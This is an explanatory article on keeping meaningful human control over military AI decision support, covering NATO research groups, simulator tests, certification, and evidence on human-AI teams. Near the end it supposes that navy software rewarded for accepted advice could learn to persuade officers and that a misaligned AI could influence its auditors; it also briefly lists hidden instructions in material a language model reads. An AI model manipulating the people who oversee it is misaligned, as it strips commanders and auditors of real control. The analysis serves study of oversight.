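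On HFM-330's dimensions, the officer in the targeting cell may do well on time and freedom of choice, because the officer is not rushed and can refuse to propose the target. The officer is weaker on understanding of the system, which includes the quality of its information. Even though every component has worked as intended, whoever designed the message format may have influenced the decision more than anyone in the cell.

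Even if the 61% is accurate, most of the decision still has to be made. At the panel in The Hague, Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that detecting the shape of a tank doesn't establish whether attacking it at that moment is lawful. Lawfulness depends on matters such as which civilians are nearby. He called the software's output a technical proxy that can support a legal judgement but never equal one.

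### Planning across several domains

Planning software goes further and suggests what to do. Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales told the same panel that this is much harder for current systems than improving awareness of a situation. It also leaves fewer people able to catch a mistake. If software misreads a satellite image, several people may look at the result before anyone acts, but if it recommends an attack, only one person may review the recommendation.

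The problem grows in *multi-domain operations*, in which armed forces coordinate at sea, on land, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. To disable an enemy radar, for example, a force might bomb it, jam it or break into its network. Few officers know all three methods well, so a commander may depend on software to compare them. The challenges listed in NATO STO's summary of the HFM-377 symposium include choosing the best available effect and giving different commands a common picture of events. According to NATO STO's programme, Karel van den Bosch presented a paper there on decision support and meaningful human control in such operations.

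The most concrete advice for designers came from van Diggelen at the panel in The Hague. Woodcock reports him saying that users can more easily be critical and overcome the software's mistakes when it sets out the pros and cons of several actions than when it simply presents its top recommendation. Explanations should be brief enough to read in the time available. Software may calculate troop safety or mission effectiveness, but a commander should decide how much of one to give up for the other.

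The last requirement is easy to break by accident. Suppose plan A has a 90% chance of success and would cost 12 casualties on average, while plan B has a 75% chance and would cost four. The software scores each plan by taking its chance of success and subtracting some points for each casualty:

| Points subtracted per casualty | Plan A | Plan B | Recommended plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 71 | A |
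| 3 | 54 | 63 | B |

The recommendation changes at just under two points per casualty. If the commander sees only the ranking, whoever chose the number of points per casualty has decided how to weigh the soldiers' lives against the mission. Showing the chance of success and the expected casualties separately lets the commander make that decision.

A commander may also want a plan that the software never produced, such as waiting a day. The software should therefore let the staff enter their own plans, and it should assess those plans in the same way as its own. Whether the staff do so depends on how much time they have. Klonowska noted that people interact with decision support very differently when they have one hour than when they have three or five. With one hour, a staff will probably choose from the software's list.

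### The Amsterdam symposium

The HFM-377 symposium, held in Amsterdam on 21–22 October 2024 with 180 participants from 28 countries, covered these questions and information warfare. One aim was to separate what the organisers saw as perceived problems, such as the fear of "killer robots", from the real difficulties of fast and complex warfare. This contrast is too sharp, because speed and complexity are two of the reasons people worry about autonomous weapons. But the symposium did extend the discussion of control to how people interpret data and coordinate the effects of different forces.

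NATO STO's programme lists contributions from Erin Chiou on trust in AI agents, Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine on human-machine cooperation, and Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken on the ethics of battlefield decision support. Carl Miller, who founded a centre for social media analysis at the British think tank Demos, gave a keynote.

Several papers concerned *cognitive warfare*, the attempt to influence how an opponent's population or forces think and act. In *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare*, van Diggelen, Rowa and colleagues (2025) expect AI to intensify foreign information operations on social media, perhaps until they overwhelm human defenders. They want to use AI to give the defence enough scale and speed. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, Kosack and Krüger also want people and AI to work together against such operations, but recognise that AI's risks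 lead to calls for human control.

Suppose software flags 50,000 suspicious posts a day and a person needs one minute to judge each. Judging them all would take 833 hours a day, or more than 100 people on eight-hour shifts. A small unit can't review every flagged post, so most of its control has to come from rules set beforehand. It might let the software group posts and trace how they spread, but require a person to approve every public accusation and every reply.

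Those rules need to consider more than whether a post is true. The symposium's summary argues that the effects of an influence operation matter more than whether its information is true. A foreign service might promote an accurate story about a barracks accident to thousands of new recruits, and a confused citizen might start a false rumour. To tell these cases apart, an officer needs to know who is spreading a story, who sees it and how they react. Much of that information belongs to social media companies, so the summary says nations should treat access to it as a security matter. Without that access, the officer can't make an informed choice, even with a good console.

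Judging posts by their effects is also dangerous in a democracy. A ministry could treat accurate criticism as an attack because it lowers morale. The unit's officers might have excellent control over their software and still use it to monitor people who have done nothing wrong. HFM-330's description doesn't settle whether that use is acceptable, just as it doesn't settle whether a shot is lawful. Someone outside the unit should review its rules.

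Information warfare can also affect the people who are supposed to exercise control. In *From Exploitation to Augmentation* (2024), Kox, van Riemsdijk and Kerstholt warn that AI can use people's profiles to target them individually and manipulate them into choices that conflict with their true values. An officer might spend months reading posts that make an ethnic group seem dangerous, then have to judge an ambiguous report about someone from that group. The posts could influence that judgment even if the officer had enough time, several options and a good understanding of the software.

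None of the six dimensions clearly covers manipulation that changes how much a person cares about a harm without changing any factual belief, though "understanding of the situation" comes closest. Such manipulation would also be very hard to measure, since everyone's values come partly from other people. A second opinion from someone with different sources of information may be the best practical safeguard.

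The symposium's warning that human factors may again be the first thing sacrificed for speed applies partly to the HFM Panel's own work, because the summary calls on the panel to address the danger. A unit might receive three versions of an analysis tool in the time it takes researchers to plan, run and publish one study of how people use it. The summary therefore supports repeated testing in operational settings, and cooperation between users, engineers and scientists from the start of a project. It also recommends that industry, researchers and governments develop funding schemes together. The proposals are sensible, but the summary gives no deadlines or budgets.

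### When an opponent chooses the errors

A panel at the HFM-322 workshop considered how adversaries might exploit uncertainty, and how they might exploit systems that people trust highly.

If a safeguard refers every doubtful case to a person, an opponent can overload the reviewers by making many situations ambiguous. The targeting cell could then become too slow to act, or its commander could lower the standard of proof to clear the queue.

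As people come to trust a reliable system, fewer of them check it, so one successful deception can go further. If five headquarters use the same fusion system, a single deception may mislead all five.

This also limits the value of the arithmetic above, because the 90%, 85% and 80% describe how often each stage was right in past conditions. An opponent who knows a system's weak points can try to create the conditions in which it fails, and the chance that all three stages are right may then be much lower than 61%. Commanders can reduce the risk by using sources that don't share the same weakness. They can also check some confident results at random, because an opponent can't plan around random checks. Both measures take analysts away from other work.

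### The 2025 meeting on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, adds another stage to the chain. A language model might summarise ten reports for the targeting cell and turn "possibly a launcher" into "a launcher". The officer would read a fluent sentence with no sign that "possibly" had been dropped.

The HFM Panel and NATO's information systems researchers held a joint meeting, IST-HFM-225, on military applications of generative AI. It took place in Wachtberg, Germany, on 18–20 March 2025, according to Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The meeting doesn't appear to have produced a joint finding on human control.

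One account, *Rethinking Trust* (2025), comes from Messier 42, a company that presented its own work there. It argues that AI should enhance command judgement, not replace it. It lists threats such as inputs designed to deceive a system, corrupted data from compromised sensors, and instructions hidden in material that a language model reads. The safeguards it recommends include identity checks and records of where information came from. These records would help with the lost confidence value, but a secure record can still contain an honest mistake. The company is also a supplier arguing for the kind of security it works on, so its account is weak evidence of what the other participants concluded.

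Another meeting, IST-238, followed in 2026. The Royal Military Academy described its aim as sharing knowledge of the technology and its military uses and helping to start new NATO research. The meeting's number no longer includes "HFM". That may be purely administrative, but it is consistent with the worry raised at the symposium that human factors could be left behind.

### Control or informed judgement?

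Klonowska thinks "meaningful human control" has serious limitations when applied beyond autonomous weapons. The word "control" implies that the person stands above the machine and can direct its workings. It also implies that the person judges independently, although nobody can cleanly separate the machine's influence from the person's own thinking. And it encourages people to treat control as a yes-or-no question, as if meeting a list of conditions guaranteed it.

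On this view, "informed judgement" better describes the role of the officer in the targeting cell, who needs to understand the evidence, know its limits and be able to reach their own conclusion. HFM-330's description fits awkwardly here because it requires people to influence the AI-based system, and the officer doesn't steer the recogniser or the fusion systems. Rejecting a recommendation prevents an unwanted effect but leaves the software unchanged.

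Davison, speaking earlier on the same question, called the focus on human control or agency critical because it anchors the discussion in people's legal obligations and ethical responsibilities in war. He accepted that decision support differs from an autonomous weapon, and said the task with decision support is to preserve human judgement. To him, this means users can cross-check information, have time to deliberate, and know enough about the system's limits to challenge it. He also asked whether the law of armed conflict sets a speed limit, since a person needs time to apply it.

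Klonowska's objection to yes-or-no answers applies less to the NATO groups than to diplomats, because the six dimensions are matters of degree. Her point about mixed influence is a stronger objection, because an officer who has used a ranking tool for a year may have come to see its priorities as common sense, and no interview or display can fully undo that.

"Informed judgement" also has a weakness, because it can leave out the power to act on that judgement. An analyst may judge correctly that a filter is unreliable and have no way to get it changed. It is better to use both terms, for different people. The officer who receives the red symbol needs informed judgement and real freedom to reject the symbol. The organisation needs control over the software, including the thresholds, the message formats and the number of points a planning tool subtracts for a casualty. If the officer reports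 that confidence values are missing, someone must have the authority to make the engineers put them back.

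## How could anyone test whether control is present?

Christopher Miller, one of the researchers behind plays, evaluated the HFM-322 workshop in Berlin and concluded that the group largely had a definition of meaningful human control but still needed a test, a process and metrics. Metrics are the quantities to measure, such as how many seconds an officer needs to judge a boat. A test compares those quantities with a pass mark. A process specifies who runs the test and when, and what happens to a system that fails.

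The HFM-330 task group, whose report appeared four years after the workshop, closed some of these gaps. It adopted a working description of control, and its lifecycle outlines a process. Its 17 methods include metrics for situational awareness, which is one part of control. But its draft requirements let each project choose its own pass marks, so the test is still mostly missing. NATO STO's summary of the 2024 symposium in Amsterdam, held three years after the workshop Miller evaluated, also called for "robust evaluation metrics".

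### Planting errors in a simulator

A test for control has to examine the user as well as the machine. *Principles into Practice*, an ethics tool made with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, defines control as having intentions about what a thing should do and the ability to make it do that. Drawing on the philosopher Deane Baker, it adds that the user must know how to make the thing do it. If a device has an unlabelled off switch, a user who doesn't know about it isn't in control of the device, but a colleague who does might be.

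The most direct test is to put real users in a simulator, plant errors in the software's advice and see whether the users prevent the harm. Suppose a warship's software recommends an action for each of 100 boats, and 10 of its recommendations are wrong. An officer overrules 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 5 of the 90 right ones. The officer's score is the first rate minus the second, 80% − 6%, or about 74 points. An officer who approves everything would score zero, and so would one who overrules half the recommendations at random, because both rates would be 50%.

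The testers should count a refusal only if it stops the gun, so that a broken stop button also produces a score of zero. They can then repeat the test with 60, 20 and 3 seconds per boat. If the score falls from 74 points to 5 as the time gets shorter, they have found roughly where the officer's control becomes nominal. A buyer could then replace "sufficient time" with a defensible number.

Ten planted errors are too few for a precise result. If an officer catches 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Planting many more errors in a simulator session would narrow that range, but it would probably also make officers look more watchful than they are on a quiet night at sea, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen.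 People missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, and 30% when only 1 screen in 100 did.

Control fixed in advance needs a different test, since there may be no officer to observe. Van Diggelen and colleagues offer their five patterns as a source of initial requirements for testing. For a weapon that follows exact instructions, testers could ask the planner to write down what the weapon will do in 20 situations, then run all 20. They should include some that the planner hasn't thought of, such as the funeral procession. A planner who predicts the weapon's behaviour correctly in 12 of the 20 has much less control than the mission plan suggests.

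### Certifying the crew with the machine

One version of Cummings's certification idea covers the human-machine team instead of the machine alone. The simulator results support this approach. A gun might pass every software test and still be dangerous with a crew who can't read its display, while an expert crew might operate a rather poor gun safely.

Armed forces already certify crews for complicated weapons, so they have instructors, simulators and records to build on. But the quality of the exercises matters a great deal. Hawley criticised Patriot training for relying on rote drills, which can let a crew pass certification without ever having had to doubt the system. To be certified as in control, a crew should have to disagree with the system at least some of the time, and be right when they do.

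A team certificate also goes out of date quickly. Suppose a ship's gun has a crew of five, and each person has an even chance of moving to another post within a year. The chance that all five are still there a year later is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A navy could instead certify each role, so that any qualified officer can join any qualified crew. That is much more practical, but it doesn't test how these people work together, which was the reason for certifying a team. Perhaps a short joint exercise after each change of crew would be enough, with the full test once a year.

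### Borrowing "controllability" from cars

Car makers have had to put a number on human control for years. ISO 26262 is an international standard for preventing harm from faults in vehicles' electrical and electronic systems. It uses *controllability* for the ability of the people involved to avoid a particular harm by reacting in time. Engineers place each hazard in one of four classes:

| Class | Description | Share of people who can usually avoid the harm |
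|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Car manufacturers combine the controllability class with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises. The result determines how strict the engineering has to be. If the steering could suddenly lock at high speed, for example, few drivers could save themselves, so the manufacturer has to do much more to prevent the fault.

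On the warship, testers could make the simulated gun turn towards a fishing boat and count how many trained officers stop it. If fewer than 90% do, the designers would not be allowed to treat the officer as a reliable safeguard. This is better than adding a person to the loop and assuming that the problem is solved. But the scheme also rewards manufacturers for being optimistic about how easily people can control a hazard, because a hazard rated C1 instead of C3 requires less engineering, so someone other than the manufacturer should run the trial.

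The trials can be small for the lower classes. If all 20 officers in a trial stop the gun, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that at least 85% of such officers would. A claim of 90% requires 29 successes in a row, and a claim of 99% requires 299. A small navy may not have 299 officers qualified to use the gun, and testing the same 30 people ten times would provide weaker evidence.

Two differences from driving make the idea harder to transfer. First, ISO 26262 covers faults, but every component may have worked as designed at the gate where the courier died. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. Second, a driver can usually avoid harm by braking, whereas an officer who holds fire may let an attacker reach the ship. A military version would need separate figures for stopping wrong shots and allowing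 right ones, as in the simulator score.

### Listing moral hazards

All these tests depend on somebody choosing the right scenarios. *Moral hazard analysis* would help by adapting failure modes and effects analysis, which engineers already use for faults. A "moral hazard" here is a situation in which the system could do something morally wrong, whether or not any part of it has failed. In economics, the term means that people take more risks when someone else bears the consequences.

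A few entries for the systems in earlier examples might look like this:

| What could go wrong | Who might notice | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The system scores a hurried courier as hostile | The lookout, if there is a list of deliveries | The lookout, if the system asks early enough |
| A boat's crew try to surrender, but the boat stays on the target list | Whoever is watching the camera | The officer, if the console can remove a single boat |
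| The software marks boats from one village as hostile more often than others | Nobody on a single watch; an analyst comparing months of logs | Naval staff, by withdrawing the software |

The last entry shows why a simulator isn't enough. Each decision might look reasonable to the officer who made it, and the wrong is visible only when many decisions are viewed together. A team that has written this hazard down knows it must collect logs and assign someone to read them.

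In ordinary failure analysis, engineers often rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings to decide what to fix first. That would be a bad method for moral hazards because it could rank a minor harm above a deadly one. Killing a fishing crew might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while delaying fishing boats for an hour might score 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. A navy should deal with every hazard above a certain severity, however rare it seems, and use the multiplied scores only to rank the rest.

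The analysis also can't find a hazard that none of the participants imagines. Engineers and officers will think of jammed radios more readily than of a crew who raise a white cloth because they have no working radio. Inviting a lawyer, an aid worker and a fisher would probably improve the list of hazards more than another week with the same people.

### Ethical neglect tolerance

Miller's *ethical neglect tolerance* turns such a list into the length of time a system can go without attention before the risk of a moral wrong becomes too high.

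The calculation starts with *hazard states*, the situations in which the system could do serious wrong unless someone steps in. For example, a patrol drone might drift so close to a village that its camera can see into people's homes. Someone also has to choose *p*, the accepted probability that the drone enters a hazard state during one unattended period. The hazard rate, *r*, is the average number of times per hour that the drone enters such a state.

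As an illustration, assume that the rate is constant. The chance that the drone stays out of every hazard state for *t* hours is then e^(−*rt*), so the chance that it enters at least one is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Setting this equal to *p* and solving for *t* gives the longest acceptable period without attention:

*t* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *r*

If the accepted probability is 1% and the rate is 0.001 per hour, or one hazard state in 1,000 hours, *t* is 0.01005 / 0.001, or about 10 hours. If the drone then moves from open sea to a crowded coast, where hazard states are 20 times as common, *t* falls to about half an hour, although the drone itself has not changed. An operator who kept checking every 10 hours would accept a risk of about 18% per period instead of 1%.

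The best feature of the idea is its sensitivity to circumstances. Unlike a fixed staffing rule, the formula can show a commander, at least roughly, that moving a drone 50 kilometres has multiplied the attention it needs. Whoever uses it must also state which wrongs they are worried about and how much risk they accept.

But the 1% applies to each 10-hour period. Over 100 periods, the chance of at least one hazard state is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A navy that plans to fly the drone all year should therefore base the limit for each period on the risk it accepts for the year.

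Because the rate is constant, a drone that an operator has just checked is as likely to enter a hazard state in the next hour as one that nobody has looked at since yesterday. Checking is useful only because the operator may find the drone in a hazard state and end that state before anyone is harmed. This can work for the drone near the village, which may hover there for hours, but the system at the gate could fire within seconds of misjudging a courier. No schedule of checks will help with a hazard that quick, so the designers have to reduce the rate at which the system enters hazard states.

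In practice the hazard rate is rarely constant. Fishing boats leave port together at dawn, and what a commander knew at launch gradually goes out of date. If the rate began at zero and rose by 0.001 per hour every hour, the drone would reach the 1% limit after about four and a half hours. An opponent could also raise the rate deliberately, for instance by hiding a launcher next to a school.

Estimating the rate for rare harms is harder still. If a drone completes *T* hours of trials without entering a hazard state, the highest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is about 3 / *T* per hour. The navy would need 3,000 hours without a hazard state, or 125 days of continuous flight, to support the figure of 0.001. To support a rate of one hazard state in a million hours, it would need three million such hours, or more than 340 years with a single drone. Engineers can simulate that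 many hours, but the result then depends on how often they chose to put a village in the drone's path.

Near misses can help because they are more common than disasters. If the drone comes within a kilometre of a village 40 times for each time it flies too close, the crew can learn something from a few weeks of logs, but they would have to check that the ratio holds in new places. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two missions than for certifying that either is safe.

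### What have experiments measured?

In 2020, Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a more general measure that uses information theory to estimate a person's share of responsibility for an outcome. Roughly, the share depends on how uncertain the outcome still is to someone who knows everything the machine did. If an officer always follows the software, its label fully predicts whether the gun fires, so the officer's share is zero.

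Suppose the software labels half the boats hostile, and the officer overrules it 10% of the time for each label. The outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty in total, and 0.47 bits remain once the label is known, so the officer's share is 47%. The share is this high, even though the officer agrees with the software nine times out of ten, because an observer would find it hard to predict which boats are the exceptions. In later laboratory experiments, people classified items with a machine's help, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with how much responsibility they took and how much they felt they had.

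The measure detects nominal control well, but an officer who tossed a coin for every boat would still get a share of 100%, because the share measures influence and not whether choices are informed. Testers should therefore report the officer's share together with something like the simulator score, on which a coin-tosser would do badly.

Other studies have measured parts of control. The triage experiment recorded how much control medical staff felt they had. The 2025 and 2026 military experiments with West Point cadets, US Army aviators and Israeli personnel measured reliance on advice, workload or willingness to approve a strike. None of them combined its measures into a score for control or set a level that would count as enough.

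Ruben Verhagen, Mark Neerincx and Myrthe Tielman came closer to designing a full test in 2024, though for firefighters working with robots. They held a focus group with five experts, then proposed measuring people's awareness and performance during a simulation and interviewing them afterwards. The interviews matter because a good outcome can be due to luck. If an officer spared a fishing boat because the console froze, the log would look the same as if the officer had recognised the boat. Researchers still need to find out whether two teams of testers using this method would reach the same result.

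van Diggelen described his own methods for analysis, design and evaluation as a first step towards standards for human control. That still seems a fair description of the field. Researchers can measure most of the ingredients, and the simulator score shows that they could combine several of them without much difficulty. What they lack is evidence that any score in a simulator predicts whether a crew will stop a real mistake.

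### Testing again after a change

A test result is valid only for the people, software and surroundings in the test. Changing any of the three can invalidate it, even if the change is an improvement. Suppose the ship's software is wrong about 10 boats in 100, always in fog. The officer has learned to check it in fog and catches 9 of the 10 errors. An update halves the errors to 5, but they now occur in all weathers, and the officer catches only 1. The number of errors that get past the officer has therefore risen from 1 to 4. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team worse if it introduces errors that people don't expect.

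US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when an autonomous weapon changes, including through machine learning. Engineers can test the software overnight by replaying recordings of thousands of boats, but they can't test officers that way. A sensible compromise would be to compare the old and new versions on the recordings, and to call the officers back to the simulator whenever the new version makes errors in different cases, even if it makes fewer of them.

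Airports test baggage screeners while they work. Software inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then shows the screeners whether they caught them. A targeting cell could similarly plant false reports to see whether its officers still question the software after months of good results. It would need a dependable way to remove each false report before anyone acted on it. No one should try this with a live gun, so a gun crew's control has to be tested in a simulator, or with the gun disconnected while the crew believes it still works.

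## Does control by an operator survive AI more competent than the operator?

A navy could test its officers in a simulator and find that they catch most of the software's mistakes, but that the software makes fewer mistakes alone than with their help.

Much of the NATO work assumes that AI won't become more competent than its operator, because people add context and make sense of events in ways that machines can't. Missy Cummings defended this premise in 2021. On a warship, the software may recognise every boat's shape, but the officer may know that boats race out of the nearby harbour every year on a saint's day.

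Results from 2026 weaken the premise. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems changed people's political opinions more than champion debaters did, and that an AI increased charity donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. In the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI alone outperformed people alone on decision tasks. None of these were battlefield tests, and persuading a stranger about British policy is very different from recognising that a boat's crew wants to surrender.

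A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. An officer can be less capable than the software and still have information it lacks, as did the participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment who rejected an agent's bad plans. But this advantage shrinks whenever engineers connect the software to another data source, such as the ship's radio log.

### When does overriding help?

Suppose the software labels each boat hostile or harmless and is wrong 5% of the time, and the officer can reverse any label. Let *h* be the share of the software's errors that the officer catches, and *f* the share of its correct labels that the officer wrongly reverses. Then:

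accuracy with the officer = 0.95 − 0.95*f* + 0.05*h*

The officer improves accuracy only if 0.05*h*, the share of all labels the officer corrects, is greater than 0.95*f*, the share the officer wrongly reverses. An officer who catches 60% of the errors must therefore wrongly reverse fewer than about 3.2% of the correct labels. If the officer wrongly reverses 2% of them, accuracy rises from 95% to 96.1%.

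The software gives 19 correct labels for every wrong one, so *h* has to be more than 19 times *f*. The required ratio rises steeply as the software improves. The table shows what happens if the officer keeps catching 60% of the errors:

| Software alone is right | *h* must exceed *f* by a factor of | Highest acceptable *f* | Accuracy with the officer if *f* is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 15% | 90.4% |
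| 95% | 19 | 3.2% | 96.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.06% | 98.0% |

The same officer improves a mediocre system by ten points and makes an excellent one worse.

A good simulator score can hide this problem. The officer who scored 74 points in the earlier example caught 8 of 10 planted errors and overruled 5 of 90 correct recommendations, for a net gain. If the software is wrong only 5% of the time at sea, an officer with the same two rates would reduce accuracy from 95% to 93.7%. Testers therefore have to weight the two rates by how common errors will be in service.

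Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose every software error is a recommendation to fire at a harmless boat, and every wrongful override spares an attacker that the ship can still stop later. If the navy considers the first mistake five times as bad, an officer who catches 60% of the errors can wrongly reverse up to about 16% of the correct labels and still do more good than harm. For an incoming missile, wrongly holding fire might be the worse mistake.

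### Why the officer may get worse as the software improves

Better software may reduce the share of errors that the officer catches. The remaining errors are often in difficult cases, which may also be hard for the officer, who has less reason to look closely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. It also cites a study of radiologists reading mammograms with what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced this automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

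The officer may also reverse more correct labels, because software that detects more than the officer does will more often be right for reasons the officer can't see. If it marks an ordinary-looking boat as hostile because the hull sits slightly too low in the water, the officer may think the label is an obvious mistake. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists needless intervention in tasks that AI already does better as one way people and AI can work together badly.

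Officers who rarely judge boats themselves may also lose the skill. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, describe a vicious cycle in which operators who aren't regularly involved in a task lose skill, become less sensitive to important signals and grow complacent, so they lose track of events more often. Their organisation sees that they can't intervene effectively and responds with more automation. One of the paper's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to understand what was happening.

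There is some direct evidence of skill loss. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. That study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The pilots' result is particularly worrying for a warship, because the officer's work there is mainly mental.

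A navy could easily miss the decline. Suppose the software's accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, while the officer goes from catching 60% of its errors to 40%, and from wrongly reversing 2% of its correct labels to 3%. Their combined accuracy rises slightly, from 96.1% to 96.4%, although the software alone would now do 2.6 points better. To notice the problem, the navy has to measure the officer, the software and the combination separately. It can also have officers regularly judge boats without the software in a simulator, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

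### What happens when people and AI work together?

The best-known evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. This second difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the review in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69%, and AI alone 73%.

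When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. The first case supports the sense-making premise, but armed forces will increasingly face the second if AI keeps improving.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022–23, which gave some reason to hope that the average loss was disappearing. But *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review, found a loss of 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a comparison with AI alone. AI agents also did most of the reviewing, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. The exact figure may therefore change, but two largely separate sets of experiments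 now show an average loss.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with help from a model that was right 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. By the override formula, they must have reversed at least 15% of the model's correct answers even if they caught none of its errors, and about 22% if they caught 60% of its errors. Information about the model's accuracy and confidence did not prevent this loss of accuracy.

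An officer may still improve results despite these averages. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although the experiments with divided work may also have differed in other ways. The warship pattern divides the work similarly, with software tracking the boats and an officer judging the doubtful ones.

Feedback may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 studies in the 2024 review and found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned whether their decisions had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also received this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. At sea, an officer who spares a boat may never find out whether it was hostile, so the navy would have to provide most of the feedback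 in simulators and debriefs.

Another option is to show people only the cases that the AI is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such cases, and the AI was wrong in 76 of them. When the AI is wrong that often, a person can overrule many more of its answers and still improve overall accuracy. But one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by only 5.3 points where it was wrong and people needed to overrule it. The smaller gain wasn't statistically significant.

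*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent judgements from people and AI is more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, which is a reason to keep the officer's judgement separate. Suppose the software is right about 95% of boats and the officer about 85%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 18.5% of the boats, and these will include 85% of the software's errors. The crew shouldn't automatically side with the officer, because the software is right in 77% of the disagreements. But if the crew sent a helicopter to inspect every disputed boat, and its inspections were always right, accuracy would rise to about 99%.

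An officer can therefore be much less accurate than the software and still make the ship safer. Sending a helicopter takes time, though, and the benefit shrinks if fog misleads the officer and the software in the same way. The officer also has to judge each boat before seeing the software's label.

### An adviser that can out-argue the officer

An officer who has reached an independent judgement may still abandon it if the software can argue against it. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. They paired each participant with an AI or a human persuader for a text conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, and asked again. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and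 could win cash prizes. The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after eight hours of coaching, which included practice against it.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

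This makes the study weaker evidence against the sense-making premise, because the AI may have won by giving more arguments rather than by understanding people better. But it makes the risk on the warship more obvious. While an officer who suspects a mistake types one doubt, the AI might give a dozen reasons to fire, and the officer would have no time to check any of them.

The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that decline comes too late for an officer who has to decide within minutes. However, the participants were online volunteers, and the AI was instructed to persuade them. A trained officer with live video of the boat may be much harder to persuade. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue.

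Developers might reward a navy's software when officers accept its advice, and the software could learn to persuade them even if the navy never told it to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong objectives could influence the people responsible for auditing it. Short, checkable reasons and a judgement recorded in advance would help here too.

### Five proposals for keeping control

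Some researchers would keep the operator because responsibility can't pass to a machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three roles: to stop a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, to be someone a court can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Only the first depends directly on catching errors. An officer could be less accurate than the software and still be the moral agent who decides to fire, and society might reasonably accept a few more mistakes in return. But an officer with only nominal control isn't really making that decision.

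Seumas Miller, writing for the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025), argues that a weapon's unpredictability leaves no gap in moral responsibility, although it may leave a legal one. If he is right, commanders can be morally responsible for using the weapon even if no operator fires it. The case for keeping the operator then depends mostly on the objection to machines deciding whom to kill, which better accuracy doesn't answer.

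The NATO groups' lifecycle approach and Cummings's certification proposal shift much of the control from operators to designers and commanders. Engineers can measure error rates over thousands of cases, which no officer can do during a watch. Engineers also don't have to be better than a system to limit it, just as someone who loses every game to a chess program can still decide when to switch it off. Bryson (2026), in *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary*, a chapter for a NATO series, similarly argues that people can keep control.

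But commanders will probably use AI to choose those limits too. A captain who asks a more competent planning system where the gun should be allowed to fire has the same problem as the officer at the console, but has more time to deal with it. The captain should use that time to get independent advice, and the software shouldn't be able to change the limits the captain sets.

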